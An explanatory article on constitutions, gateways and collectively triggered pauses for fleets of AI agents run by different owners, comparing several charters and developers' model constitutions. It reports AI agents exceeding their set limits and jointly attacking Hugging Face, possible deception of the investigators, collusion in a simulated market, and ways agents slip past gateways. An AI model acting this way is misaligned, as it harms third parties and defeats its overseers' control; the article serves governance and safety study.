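# Constitutions for fleets of autonomous AI agents, and collectively triggered pauses that bind them all

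## What is a fleet of AI agents, and why might it need common rules?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions with little human input, such as sending messages, making payments or calling tools. A tool might be a web search, a company database or a payment service. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent works in a loop: the model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, uses this loop as the test of whether a system is an agent. In the report, the harness is the software that runs the loop, and the scaffold is the added software that gives the model its tools and memory.

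An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. To use other people's systems, the agent needs credentials, which are digital proofs of identity or permission that those systems check before giving it access.

### One purchase, four companies

Suppose a company asks a purchasing agent to buy new servers, with a spending limit of $20,000. The agent will have to deal with a seller, the firm that holds the company's payment details, and the firm that processes the seller's payments. All three may use agents of their own. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a published set of technical rules for such purchases. It was written because payment systems assume a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent does the buying, the seller has no obvious way to tell whether anyone authorised the purchase, or who is accountable if it goes wrong.

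AP2 addresses this with the mandate, a digitally signed credential that states what the agent may buy and pay. A person at the company first uses a screen that no language model controls to approve constraints on the purchase. The approval produces a mandate tied to the agent's cryptographic key, with an expiry date that should be as early as the task allows. The agent then agrees on an order with the seller's agent, receives a copy signed by the seller, and signs further mandates for that order and its payment. The firm that holds the payment details checks the payment mandate against the constraints and releases a payment credential. The agent passes this credential to the seller, who checks that the order is the one it offered and that the constraints allow it, then asks its payment processor to collect the money. The processor checks that the credential covers only this order.

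AP2 requires all these checks to run in ordinary deterministic code, even where a language model handles the messages, because its designers treat any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker. The seller therefore does not have to trust the buyer's agent, but it cannot control that agent either. Each of the four companies can rewrite or switch off only its own agent.

Some of this is not yet common. Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. Walmart already used agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but humans negotiated for the suppliers. Payment by agents was further along. Mastercard launched a service for it in Australia in January 2026.

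### From one agent to a fleet

A fleet is many agents acting on a shared network, under one operator or several. Control over a fleet depends more on the number of operators than on the number of agents. A company that runs five hundred agents can change their instructions, take away their tools or stop them all without anyone's permission. When several organisations send agents into the same marketplace, each controls only its own, and any rules for the whole fleet have to come from terms that all the organisations have accepted. On the open internet there may be no such terms, and an operator may not know who runs the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all.

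The owners of AI agents can be very hard to trace. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could link the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners.

A company can also end up in a fleet with many operators without deciding to join one. For example, if it builds a customer-service agent for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the company's agent is now dealing with a system that somebody else controls.

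### Why safe agents may not make a safe group

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The paper is about fleets inside a single organisation, where control is easiest.

Two agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose the forbidden outcome is that customers' bank details leave the company. That takes two abilities, reading the details and sending messages outside. If one agent can only read and another can only send, each passes any test that examines it alone, but connecting them makes the leak possible. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) contains a formal proof along these lines. If every ability followed from some single other ability, two agents together could reach only what one or the other could already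 reach. That guarantee fails once a dangerous ability requires two others jointly, so three abilities are enough to produce the problem.

This shows that a group is not guaranteed to be safe, but not that unsafe groups are common. Deployers should test agents in combination, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this as practical guidance, even for agents that have each passed their own evaluation. But testing has limits. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, an inspector must know whether the first program finishes, which is the halting problem. No general method can solve it. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in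 principle, though still intractable in general. The result concerns a test that would work for every agent, so checking a narrow agent with a few fixed tools may still be possible. It does rule out a perfect safety test for admitting agents to an open network.

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single agents with teams and found that the single agents scored about 24 percentage points higher on safety. The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They therefore recorded whether any agent tested the work, whether any discovered the harm, and whether any tried to fix it. After they accounted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the reduction came when they added attempted fixes to the analysis. Putting one agent in charge of safety restored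 the behaviours seen in single agents. A written safety document alone did not, but combining it with a safety lead was the most reliable remedy.

That remedy needs somebody with the authority to appoint a lead, and nobody in the server purchase has it. *Worse Together* (2026) studies this kind of case, in which different users each have their own agent, and finds that the arrangement can itself create coordination problems and worsen results for the group. It adds that a team lead is not always available in systems that arise on their own.

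A group of agents can fail even when no agent behaves badly or makes an error. In an example from Reid and colleagues, thousands of shopping agents notice the same small price cut and all switch to that seller, who raises prices in response, which sends them all to the next seller. Each agent's choice is sensible, but together the choices can destabilise the market. Reid and colleagues also note that when agents share a resource, an operator who tells its agents to hold back loses out to operators who do not.

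This last point is probably the best argument for common rules, because it addresses the most natural objection to them. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, said in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that controlling AI is a local problem. He advises operators to control their own agents and keep other people's out of their systems. This is sound advice against intruders, but it does little about a price spiral or a shared resource that everyone is draining, since no operator can fix either by behaving well alone.

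### The July 2026 incident

The best-known case of agents forming a group that nobody intended involved agents run by a single company, OpenAI. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, the agents went beyond the limits OpenAI had set and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of them had begun to communicate, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 later took part in the attack. OpenAI confirmed the figure of about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

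The agents were running under reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents achieved more by pooling their work than any one might have managed alone. It called the episode a "warning shot".

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that there was far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to analyse it. They do not believe this agent deceived them, but they cannot rule it out. They focused on a single week in July, although OpenAI's teams had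 seen signs of unexpected behaviour as early as May.

The incident shows that agents can turn into a group without anyone designing one, and that testing each agent alone can miss what the group can do. It also shows that authority to stop a fleet is of little use until somebody notices the need. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, eight days after the agents had got into Hugging Face's servers. Since the agents went past limits they already had, the incident counts against any scheme that relies on written rules alone. But a lack of shared rules between owners did not cause it, because one company owned all of these agents and had the authority to stop every one of them. The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary commercial agents, with their full safeguards, would do the same. Cotra concluded in her interview with Axios that AI laboratories and governments need rules that everyone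 agrees on and that somebody enforces uniformly.

### Pause, shutdown and revocation

People often use "kill switch" to mean several different things. The purchasing agent might have agreed to an $18,000 order but not yet paid for it when someone at the company spots a mistake.

A pause is a temporary, reversible order to stop acting. The agent keeps its draft order, message history and mandate, but takes no further step until someone lifts the pause. A shutdown ends the agent's operation with no built-in way to resume. The company can start another agent, but the new agent must begin the search again unless someone saved the old one's state. Revoking access leaves the agent running but removes something it needs. If the firm that holds the payment details refuses to release a payment credential, the agent cannot pay through that firm, but it can still search and send messages, and it may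 try to complete the purchase another way.

None of the three works retroactively. If the agent has already sent the seller a signed mandate, stopping the agent does not by itself cancel the mandate. Revocation can also fail because of when the agent checks its authority. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a buyer realises during a negotiation that the agent's $20,000 limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

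Ordering an agent to stop does little if it can still use its tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* therefore recommends stand-down drills, which test whether agents ordered to stop have stopped and lost their access. A pause that has to hold against an uncooperative agent will usually have to include revoking some of its access, for instance by suspending a credential until the pause ends.

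### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who study systems of many interacting machines distinguish between safety and liveness requirements. Safety means that bad things do not happen, for example that the agent never spends more than its limit. A safety failure happens at a definite moment, so an auditor can identify the payment that exceeded the limit. Liveness means that useful work continues, for example that the company's server order eventually goes through. A liveness failure is harder to identify because, however long the company has waited, the order might still go through tomorrow.

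Pausing an agent that makes purchases stops it from overspending, but also from buying anything. Every pause involves a similar tradeoff. Pausing one purchase does little harm, perhaps causing a late delivery and leaving a seller with stock set aside. The harm grows quickly with the number of agents, because other services come to depend on them and some agents do work that is dangerous to interrupt. For example, the Australian telecommunications company Telstra has tried out agents that detect network outages and repair them without human help. An order to stop every agent would stop those too, possibly during an outage.

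Fleets with many operators lack shared rules and a shared way to stop, and two proposals try to supply them. A common charter is a governing document meant to bind every agent admitted to a fleet or network, whoever owns it. A global pause is a temporary, reversible order that a defined community could call to stop every agent under the charter at once. Nobody has built such a pause for the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought the operators together to design a halt that works across platforms, and that an operator's legal protection for triggering one is unclear.

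## What makes a document a constitution for agents, and what does it contain?

In AI, "constitution" can mean either a common charter of the kind just described or a model constitution, a document that a developer uses to train or guide its own models. In the server purchase, a good model constitution might make the buyer's agent more honest, but only a charter could hold all four companies' agents to the same terms.

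### Four conditions for a charter

Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, gives a definition precise enough to tell the two apart. The paper is about buildings in which separate agents act for the building's operator, its tenants and the electricity grid. A constitution for such a group is a list of rules that machines can interpret and enforce, and it has to meet four conditions:

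1. The rules bind every agent admitted to the group, regardless of who built it.
2. They govern how members make, change and repeal lower rules, such as prices and access rights.
3. They are entrenched, meaning that changing them takes a more demanding procedure than changing an ordinary rule.
4. Machinery separate from the agents enforces them while the agents run.

The idea of rules about rule-making goes back to 1962, when the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguished choosing rules from making choices under them. People who would disagree about a particular outcome can often agree on a procedure in advance, because they do not yet know which side they will be on. For instance, a company that both buys and sells servers has reason to accept a fair rule on cancelled orders.

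Ghoroghi treats entrenchment, or how hard a rule is to change, as something to design rule by rule. A protection is weak if one party can easily bargain it away, but a rule that nobody can change may stay in force long after energy prices or the climate have made it a bad one. The argument for the separate machinery is that even well-behaved agents need it, since "no polity has ever relied on good character alone."

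In these buildings the machinery is a computer simulation that checks each command before it reaches the equipment. A marketplace would instead need a gateway, a checkpoint outside the agents that their actions must pass through. This would be weaker because a cooling plant cannot act on a command it never receives, whereas a seller could accept an order that went around the gateway, unless all the sellers had agreed to refuse such orders.

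### Why the AI developers' documents are model constitutions

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is the best known of the developers' documents. The company's training method, Constitutional AI, has a model criticise and revise its own answers against written principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised the document in October 2026. In September 2026 Microsoft released a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the MAI models it builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

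Microsoft's draft code looks much like a charter at first. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code takes precedence over the operator's policies, which take precedence over the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust how a model behaves, but they cannot override two groups of rules. The Absolute Constraints forbid help with things like chemical or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and mass surveillance. The Human Control Requirements oblige a model to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, to stay within its authorised scope, and to stop working when its authorisation expires. Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI* explains that a model is supposed to fail a task rather than break the rules.

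Parts of the draft concern fleets and pauses. Models must keep their messages to other agents simple enough for humans to follow, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). One of Microsoft's test scenarios checks whether a model stops a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the finished part. A paused agent would have to behave similarly.

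But all three documents fail the first condition, because they apply to an agent only through the model it runs on. An operator who builds a purchasing agent on Claude also adopts Anthropic's constitution, so one developer's document can cover agents with many owners. A charter, though, has to apply regardless of who built the model, and another company in the same market may use a rival's model or one with downloadable weights that it has retrained itself. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that Microsoft's code does not even cover the other models Microsoft hosts.

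The documents are more like constitutions in how they treat lower rules. Microsoft's order of authority limits what an operator's policy may contain, much as a national constitution limits ordinary laws. However, it ranks the instructions that one model receives and does not give several companies a way to make rules together. Microsoft appears to know that this is unfinished. It asked the public, among other questions, how multi-agent scenarios affect the code, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

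The fixed rules are entrenched against users and operators, but the developer can change them whenever it likes. Microsoft held a six-week consultation and promised a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027, but Microsoft still decides the final wording. OpenAI also made its own decision to issue its October revision.

The last condition, separate enforcement, matters most for agents that may misbehave. A developer relies mainly on training, so the model that applies the rules is also the one they restrain, though Microsoft also plans guardrails and monitoring around its models. Training shapes a model's inclinations, while a charter sets what an agent is permitted to do regardless of them. Ghoroghi considers the two complementary, which seems right, because a gateway has fewer violations to block if most of the agents passing through it are already trying to behave.

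### Charters for agents with many owners

Several authors have written documents for agents in general, and these meet the four conditions to very different degrees.

The most detailed example is *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026). Despite its name, the protocol is not Anthropic's training method. It places a checking engine between agents and their actions, and sets prohibitions that neither the agent nor the people in charge of it can lift. It therefore does well on lower rules and entrenchment. Whether the engine is separate from the agent depends on the installation. In the strongest version, the engine runs inside protected hardware, and in a middle version it is a separate process that the agent cannot modify. In the weakest, it is a software library inside the application, and Sato calls its protection against suppression only "probabilistic."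 The protocol binds only operators who choose to install it.

The eleven articles of the AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Constitution* (2026) focus mainly on keeping the enforcing software separate from the agent. The two may not share memory or a computing environment. Every action the agent takes must pass through the software, because a single way around it would defeat the design. If the software breaks down, it must refuse actions or escalate them rather than let them through. These articles, too, bind only systems whose builders decide to comply.

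NIP-AA is a constitution for agents on Nostr, an open network where users sign messages with cryptographic keys and publish them through independent relays. It is the most democratic of these charters, because qualified agents can propose and ratify clauses, but it has the weakest enforcement. A server uses the public record to score each agent's compliance but cannot block anything. Any member, or any of the human "guardians" who sponsor agents, can file a public sanction. The accused agent has seven days to respond, and ignoring the sanction lowers its score. This may work on members who care about their reputation, but it would not have prevented an overspend.

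Chris Meniw, an Argentine researcher and lawyer, took another approach in the Meniw Protocol's *Universal Constitution of AI Agents* (2026). Agents are supposed to read its 21 articles and weigh them before acting. By its own terms, the document does not override an agent's safety policy or its operator's lawful instructions. It is therefore advice, and does not meet the conditions on binding force and separate enforcement.

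There is little evidence that anyone has adopted these charters, and none of it shows that competing companies have accepted a common one. Sato, Meniw and Ghoroghi each wrote alone, and none of them names an outside organisation that has put its agents under the rules. Sato works at MyAuberge, a Japanese travel company that also appears in the protocol's examples. Sato's protocol is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. Such drafts expire after six months, this one on December 28, 2026. Argentina's national radio has covered Meniw's work, but that doesn't show that anyone has adopted it. NIP-AA comes with software that agents can install to join, though its introduction gives no membership figures. The AEGIS Initiative lets anyone use its text under an open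 licence.

### The parts of a charter

Many of these texts begin with principles, which explain what the rules are for. The Meniw Protocol ranks five, with human life first, followed by freedom from manipulation, dignity and basic rights, democratic processes, and cultural diversity. An agent must test each action against them in that order and refuse if it finds a violation. Principles this broad are hard to enforce from outside the agent, because ordinary code cannot inspect an order for four servers and calculate its effect on dignity. In practice, they probably guide the people who write the narrower rules and settle disputes about them.

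For forbidden actions, Sato sets out three tiers:

- Tier 0 applies everywhere. Some of its prohibitions are absolute, including those on child sexual abuse material and on helping with genocide. Others, such as those on assisting with weapons of mass destruction and financing terrorism, allow exceptions for particular uses, for instance in a government defence laboratory. An exception needs a legal basis, an auditor's signature and an expiry date.
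- Tier 1 contains the law of particular countries, on matters such as fraud, data protection and competition. The operator declares which countries' laws apply, and an auditor has to verify each rule before it takes effect.
- Tier 2 contains an operator's own ethical standards, beyond what the law requires. The operator can override them, but has to declare that it has done so.

Another tier covers budgets and usage limits. An agent refused under this tier always has a way to proceed, such as waiting for the budget to reset or shrinking the task.

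The draft's choice of which rules allow exceptions is odd in places. No authority can exempt an agent from the rule against expressing emotions that its recorded reasoning does not support. Yet the ban on facilitating torture allows exceptions for regulated professionals with statutory authority, even though the UN convention the draft cites prohibits torture in all circumstances. This seems like a good argument against letting one person write the list of rules that nobody can override.

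The protocol's most useful idea is to check twice. The engine first compares an agent's request with the prohibitions. If nothing matches, the request goes to the system's ordinary permission check, which may refer it to a human. If the human approves, the engine compares that approval with the same prohibitions before anything happens. A forbidden approval has no effect, and the human can submit a different decision. The second check is there because people can authorise crimes. Sato's example is a manager who approves an agent's plan to manipulate a market.

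The second check is less strict than it sounds. When an action breaks a Tier 1 rule, a human can cite a statute or court order as the legal basis for it. The engine records the citation and lets the action proceed without checking whether the citation is valid. Market manipulation is a Tier 1 matter, so the manager in the example could still get the trade through with a false citation. In that case, the protocol guarantees only a signed record that the regulator can find later.

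Access rules determine which resources an agent can use and how. The AEGIS Initiative uses default-deny, so an agent can do only what someone has explicitly allowed. Each grant names the agent, the action and the resource, so permission to read one database does not let the agent write to it or access another. If no grant exists, the gateway refuses at once, without assessing the risk or asking a human. If an operator withdraws a grant, the withdrawal takes effect at the next check, even if the session is still running.

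Sato's engine has the opposite default: it passes on any action that no prohibition matches. That is safe only if the permission check behind it is strict. A list of forbidden actions doesn't stop harms that are missing from it, while default-deny blocks useful work that nobody thought to permit. A charter for an open network should probably have both, with grants to limit what each agent can reach and prohibitions to limit what anyone can grant. Even together, they would miss the leak of customers' bank details described earlier, where one agent could read and another could send. Both agents would hold valid grants, so catching the leak would require a rule about combinations of agents.

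When rules conflict within Sato's tiers, the most restrictive one applies, and an operator's ethical standard cannot permit what the law forbids. The engine checks for such conflicts when it loads the rules, so that an agent does not encounter them during a task. For conflicts between two countries' laws, the operator chooses in advance whether to follow the stricter law, follow its main country's law, or ask a human. In the draft's example, a travel agent wants to share a guest's location with a logistics firm, which Japanese law allows with notice and European law forbids. The operator has chosen the stricter law, so the engine blocks the transfer. The operator then has to obtain a legal decision that permits the transfer and have an auditor approve the updated rule.

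The last component is the amendment procedure. Changing Tier 0 requires a new published standard from the IETF. Tier 1 rules follow the law, and when a law changes, the engine suspends the affected rule and puts the actions it governs on hold. If 30 days pass without an updated rule or a human override, the engine refuses those actions. NIP-AA ties the procedure to the number of agents that have reached the third of its four levels of autonomy above basic membership. With none, human guardians alone ratify clauses. With one or two, guardians still ratify, but a single agent can veto. With three or more, ratification takes two-thirds of the qualified agents, and the guardians lose their authority. Three is a very low number for handing over a constitution, particularly because NIP-AA counts agents rather than owners, so one person might run all three. A charter could also use its amendment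 section to protect an emergency clause naming who may stop the fleet.

### A building's charter, rule by rule

Ghoroghi supplies a complete sample charter for an imaginary office building, in which every rule is machine-readable. One standing rule, which supports the others, is that commands can reach the building's equipment only through the verifier, the simulation that checks them. Four entrenched rules come under it.

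The first caps the temperature in occupied rooms at 28 °C. It protects people who take no part in the bargaining, some of whom tolerate heat badly, and Ghoroghi acknowledges that the figure is a political choice. The second keeps the cooling plant within its manufacturer's safe range. The third limits the building's electricity demand to what its grid connection agreement allows. The fourth gives the building a carbon allowance for each period.

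The verifier blocks any command that would break one of the first three rules. Making a forbidden action impossible to carry out is called regimentation. The building settles its carbon allowance later, against meter readings, because a single afternoon adds little carbon and forecasts of how clean the grid's electricity will be are unreliable. An agent that keeps exceeding the allowance loses reputation, then faces sanctions, and may finally be excluded. In general, an action should be blocked in advance when its harm is immediate and falls on people who cannot renegotiate, and when the verifier can check the action in time.

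Ordinary rules rank below these. For example, the normal comfort range is 21 to 26 °C, and the tenants' agent may raise the upper limit by one degree if the tenants receive compensation. The parties to an ordinary rule can change it by recording their consent. Changing an entrenched rule requires advance notice, the consent of every class of party, and a human signature.

Suppose that at 13:20:00 on a hot afternoon, the grid's agent offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between 14:00 and 16:00. The contract requires an answer within 60 seconds. The payment grows with the size of the cut, so the operator's agent aims for 150 kilowatts by letting the cooling system's water run three degrees warmer. The tenants' agent agrees to raise the comfort limit to 27 °C.

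The verifier predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 °C, plus or minus one degree. It tests entrenched rules against the worst case, which here is 28.5 °C and over the ceiling, so it refuses the plan at 13:20:19 and explains why. The operator's agent then proposes a two-degree rise, some cooling in advance, and a cut of 120 kilowatts. The new prediction is 26.9 °C, or 27.9 °C at worst, so the verifier accepts the plan at 13:20:47.

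The second plan passes by only a tenth of a degree, so the verifier would have to refuse it too if the margin of error were 1.2 degrees instead of one. Ghoroghi acknowledges that the one-degree figure is only illustrative and real margins over several hours are often larger. The charter therefore has to regulate its own verifier. The operator can appeal a refusal to an independent body, where humans decide using the verifier's record of past errors as evidence, and receives compensation if the refusal was the verifier's mistake. The example covers one kind of event in one building, and all its rules concern things a sensor or meter can measure. Rules about fair dealing would be much harder to write this way.

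### Six rules for purchasing agents

To see how much harder, imagine a marketplace where companies send agents to buy and sell computer equipment. A short charter for it might contain these six rules:

1. No order takes effect until the marketplace's gateway has checked it.
2. An agent may use only the abilities that its operator has registered for it.
3. No agent may spend more than the limit its operator has approved.
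4. An agent should buy what the person who approved the purchase would recognise as the thing they asked for.
5. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies. If the gateway cannot tell whether a rule forbids an order, the order waits for a named person at the buying company.
6. Rules 1, 3, 5 and 6 change only with notice, the consent of buyers, sellers and payment firms as separate groups, and a human signature. A simple majority of operators can change the others.

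The set includes a principle (rule 4), a forbidden action (rule 3), an access rule (rule 2), and rules on conflict and amendment.

A company tells its agent to buy four servers for up to $20,000. The agent finds a seller who offers them for $19,200, but only with a three-year support contract at $150 a month. The contract adds $5,400, so the full cost is $24,600.

The agent submits the order to the gateway, as rule 1 requires. The outcome under rule 2 depends on what the operator registered. If the entry reads "order hardware", it doesn't cover the support contract, and the gateway refuses the order at once. If it reads "order equipment and related services", it covers the order, but rule 3 is ambiguous because "spend" could mean the $19,200 due now or the $24,600 that the company would owe over three years. Rule 4 does not settle the question. The company may be glad of the support, or it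 may feel that its agent has tricked it into a subscription.

The gateway cannot determine whether rule 3 forbids the order, so under rule 5 it holds the order and contacts the named person, a purchasing manager. She thinks the support is worth having and clicks "approve". A second check of the kind that Sato proposes would now examine her approval. If the marketplace counts the full cost as spending, approving the order breaks rule 3, just as the agent's request did. She first has to raise the limit to $25,000, if she has the authority, and then approve the order. This extra step means that someone has knowingly agreed to the larger sum, but it is a nuisance, and the seller's offer may expire in the meantime.

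After a few such cases the members will want to define "spend". A majority might adopt an ordinary rule that it includes every payment to which a contract commits the buyer. That makes rule 3 stricter and seems harmless. But a majority could also decide that only the first payment counts, and then an agent with a $20,000 limit could commit its company to almost any amount in monthly instalments. Rule 3 would no longer protect the company, even though its wording hadn't changed. In Sato's draft, a lower tier cannot narrow a prohibition in a higher one. The purchasing charter needs a similar rule, and it needs someone to decide whether a given definition narrows rule 3, which may itself be disputed.

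### Short rules or long explanations?

The six rules fit on half a page, while the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution is as long as a short book. It has a brief list of things Claude must never do, but most of the text explains what Anthropic wants and why, so that Claude can use judgment in situations the writers did not foresee. OpenAI moved in the same direction in October 2026, when it cut much of the Model Spec's detailed guidance on style. Its reason was that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

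The case for long explanations is that short rules cover only what their writers thought of. An ordinary sales tactic was enough to get the support contract around rule 3. A model given the reason for the limit, which was to stop the company from owing more than it meant to, would probably have counted the monthly payments without a definition. Microsoft asks its models to use this kind of judgment about possible harms. According to Help Net Security, they should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and how directly a request would contribute to it.

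Short rules are easier to verify. Under the AEGIS Initiative's design, the same request under the same rules and circumstances must always produce the same decision, so an outsider can rerun it to check whether the gateway applied the rules correctly. A model's judgment can't be checked this way. Two models may also interpret the same passage differently, and a capable agent can convince itself that an exception is justified. That last risk seems to be why the stricter parts of Microsoft's code count breaking a rule as a failure even if the agent completes the task.

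A short constitution can still be unclear. One of Sato's absolute prohibitions is on manipulation, which the draft defines as influencing people by exploiting a bias, a vulnerability or their lack of information, for gain and at their material expense. The definition is reasonable, but an engine that matches actions against a list cannot detect intent or work out who benefits. Sato admits this and tells operators to add a separate classifier where they need one. The rule is then only as reliable as the classifier, although the draft still calls it absolute. Long documents can be unclear too. Microsoft asked the public where its language is too loose to evaluate, and whether anyone can make "human flourishing" more concrete.

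The argument for short rules is stronger for a fleet with many owners than for a single developer. Anthropic can train Claude on its explanations and then test whether they had the intended effect. The members of a marketplace cannot train one another's agents, and they have little reason to trust a stranger's agent that claims to have internalized the explanations, but they can check its orders. The enforceable part of a charter should therefore consist mostly of rules that a gateway can apply, such as spending limits and registered abilities. The reasons are still worth writing down, because the purchasing manager and anyone who hears an appeal will need them.

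## How can one set of rules bind agents that belong to different owners?

A marketplace that adopts the six purchasing rules must still enforce them on agents it does not own. It cannot retrain a buyer's agent, rewrite its instructions or inspect its memory, and the buyer has good reasons not to allow any of this. But the marketplace does control which agents it admits, how it penalizes violations, and which orders it carries out.

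The ways of binding an agent run roughly from weak to strong:

| Means | What it requires | Whom it reaches | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | A way to put the rules in front of the agent | Any agent that reads them | Ignore the text or interpret it loosely |
| Training | Control of the model | Every agent built on that model | Switch models, or retrain one with downloadable weights |
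| Contract between operators | A known operator and a way to enforce the contract | Operators who signed | Hide what the agent is, or accept the cost of a breach |
| Reputation and sanctions | Monitoring, plus a lasting identity or a deposit | Members with something to lose | Hide violations, or rejoin under a new name |
| Refusal of service | Gateways that check credentials | Any agent that needs the service | Use a service that does not check, or a member as go-between |
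| Regimentation | Control of every route to the action, and a rule that code can test | Any agent that attempts the action | Find an unguarded route, or split the harm into permitted steps |

Text and training act on the agent itself, so they depend on its owner or on the model's developer. Refusal of service and regimentation can constrain an agent even if its owner has agreed to nothing, because they act on something the agent needs. Two detailed designs from 2026, the Covenant and AgentCity, rely heavily on this kind of constraint.

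### Rules that an agent only reads

A written rule is easy to issue but weak when obeying it would cost the agent's owner money. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026), using a simulated market. Two agents each ran a firm and decided in every round how much of two products to make. The firms could raise prices without exchanging a message if each left one product to the other. With no rule, severe collusion of this kind appeared in 50% of 90 runs. With a written ban in both agents' prompts, it appeared in 44.4%, which is not a reliable improvement, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. In a third set of runs, software fined the firms for signs of collusion instead of a written ban being used, and severe collusion appeared in 5.6%.

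Written instructions can work well when they tell agents how to do what their users already want. One test in *Worse Together* used a fully booked clinic, where each urgent patient's agent had to get a same-day appointment and rebook the patient it displaced. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 managed both in 70.5% of cases. The researchers then told every agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent handling all the patients. But the researchers controlled every agent's prompt. In a fleet with many owners, each operator would have to add the instructions itself, and the others could not easily check that it had.

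*Aligning AI Teams* compared a shared safety document with a named safety lead, which is close to comparing a charter with an official who can act on it. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the researchers designed the task so that no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview scored 59 points below a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

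Across the models, these changes raised the score of the ordinary team by:

- 15 points for a safety document that the manager wrote and shared with every coder
- 26 points for a safety lead
- 32 points for both together

On average, the lead was enough to close the 24-point gap described earlier, but the document was not. The document seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious about its own part. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, which is a bad sign for any charter that relies on such a clause.

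The effects were smaller on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview teams scored 3 points below a single agent, and the other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below. The document and lead together brought every model's teams except Opus 4.6's to within a few points of a single agent. All the agents ran on Claude models, so other developers' models may behave differently.

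As in the server purchase, nobody in a fleet with many owners could appoint such a lead, let alone give it this lead's power to change any agent's files. Such a fleet could easily adopt the document, but the document was the less effective remedy.

Training shapes a model's behaviour more deeply than a prompt does, but a later owner can undo it. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, retrained a model with downloadable weights on examples of bad advice and insecure code, then placed the resulting agents in unrelated simulated markets, with the rules in their prompts. These agents broke the rules far more often than agents retrained on good examples. An operator could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's good behaviour by training it on poor-quality data for another purpose.

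### What contracts and penalties add

A contract binds the operator rather than the agent. Amazon tells its sellers that AI agents using its services must identify themselves as automated, follow its Agent Policy, and stop when Amazon asks. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* dates these rules to March 2026 and connects them with an earlier dispute over covert agent access to the marketplace. According to ConductAtlas's copy of the terms, Amazon may limit agents' access at its sole discretion.

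The duty to stop on request gives Amazon something like a pause over outside agents, though only within its own services. Amazon can enforce this duty because it knows who its sellers are and they want to keep selling. The duty is much less effective against an agent that poses as a human shopper or an operator who never signed an agreement.

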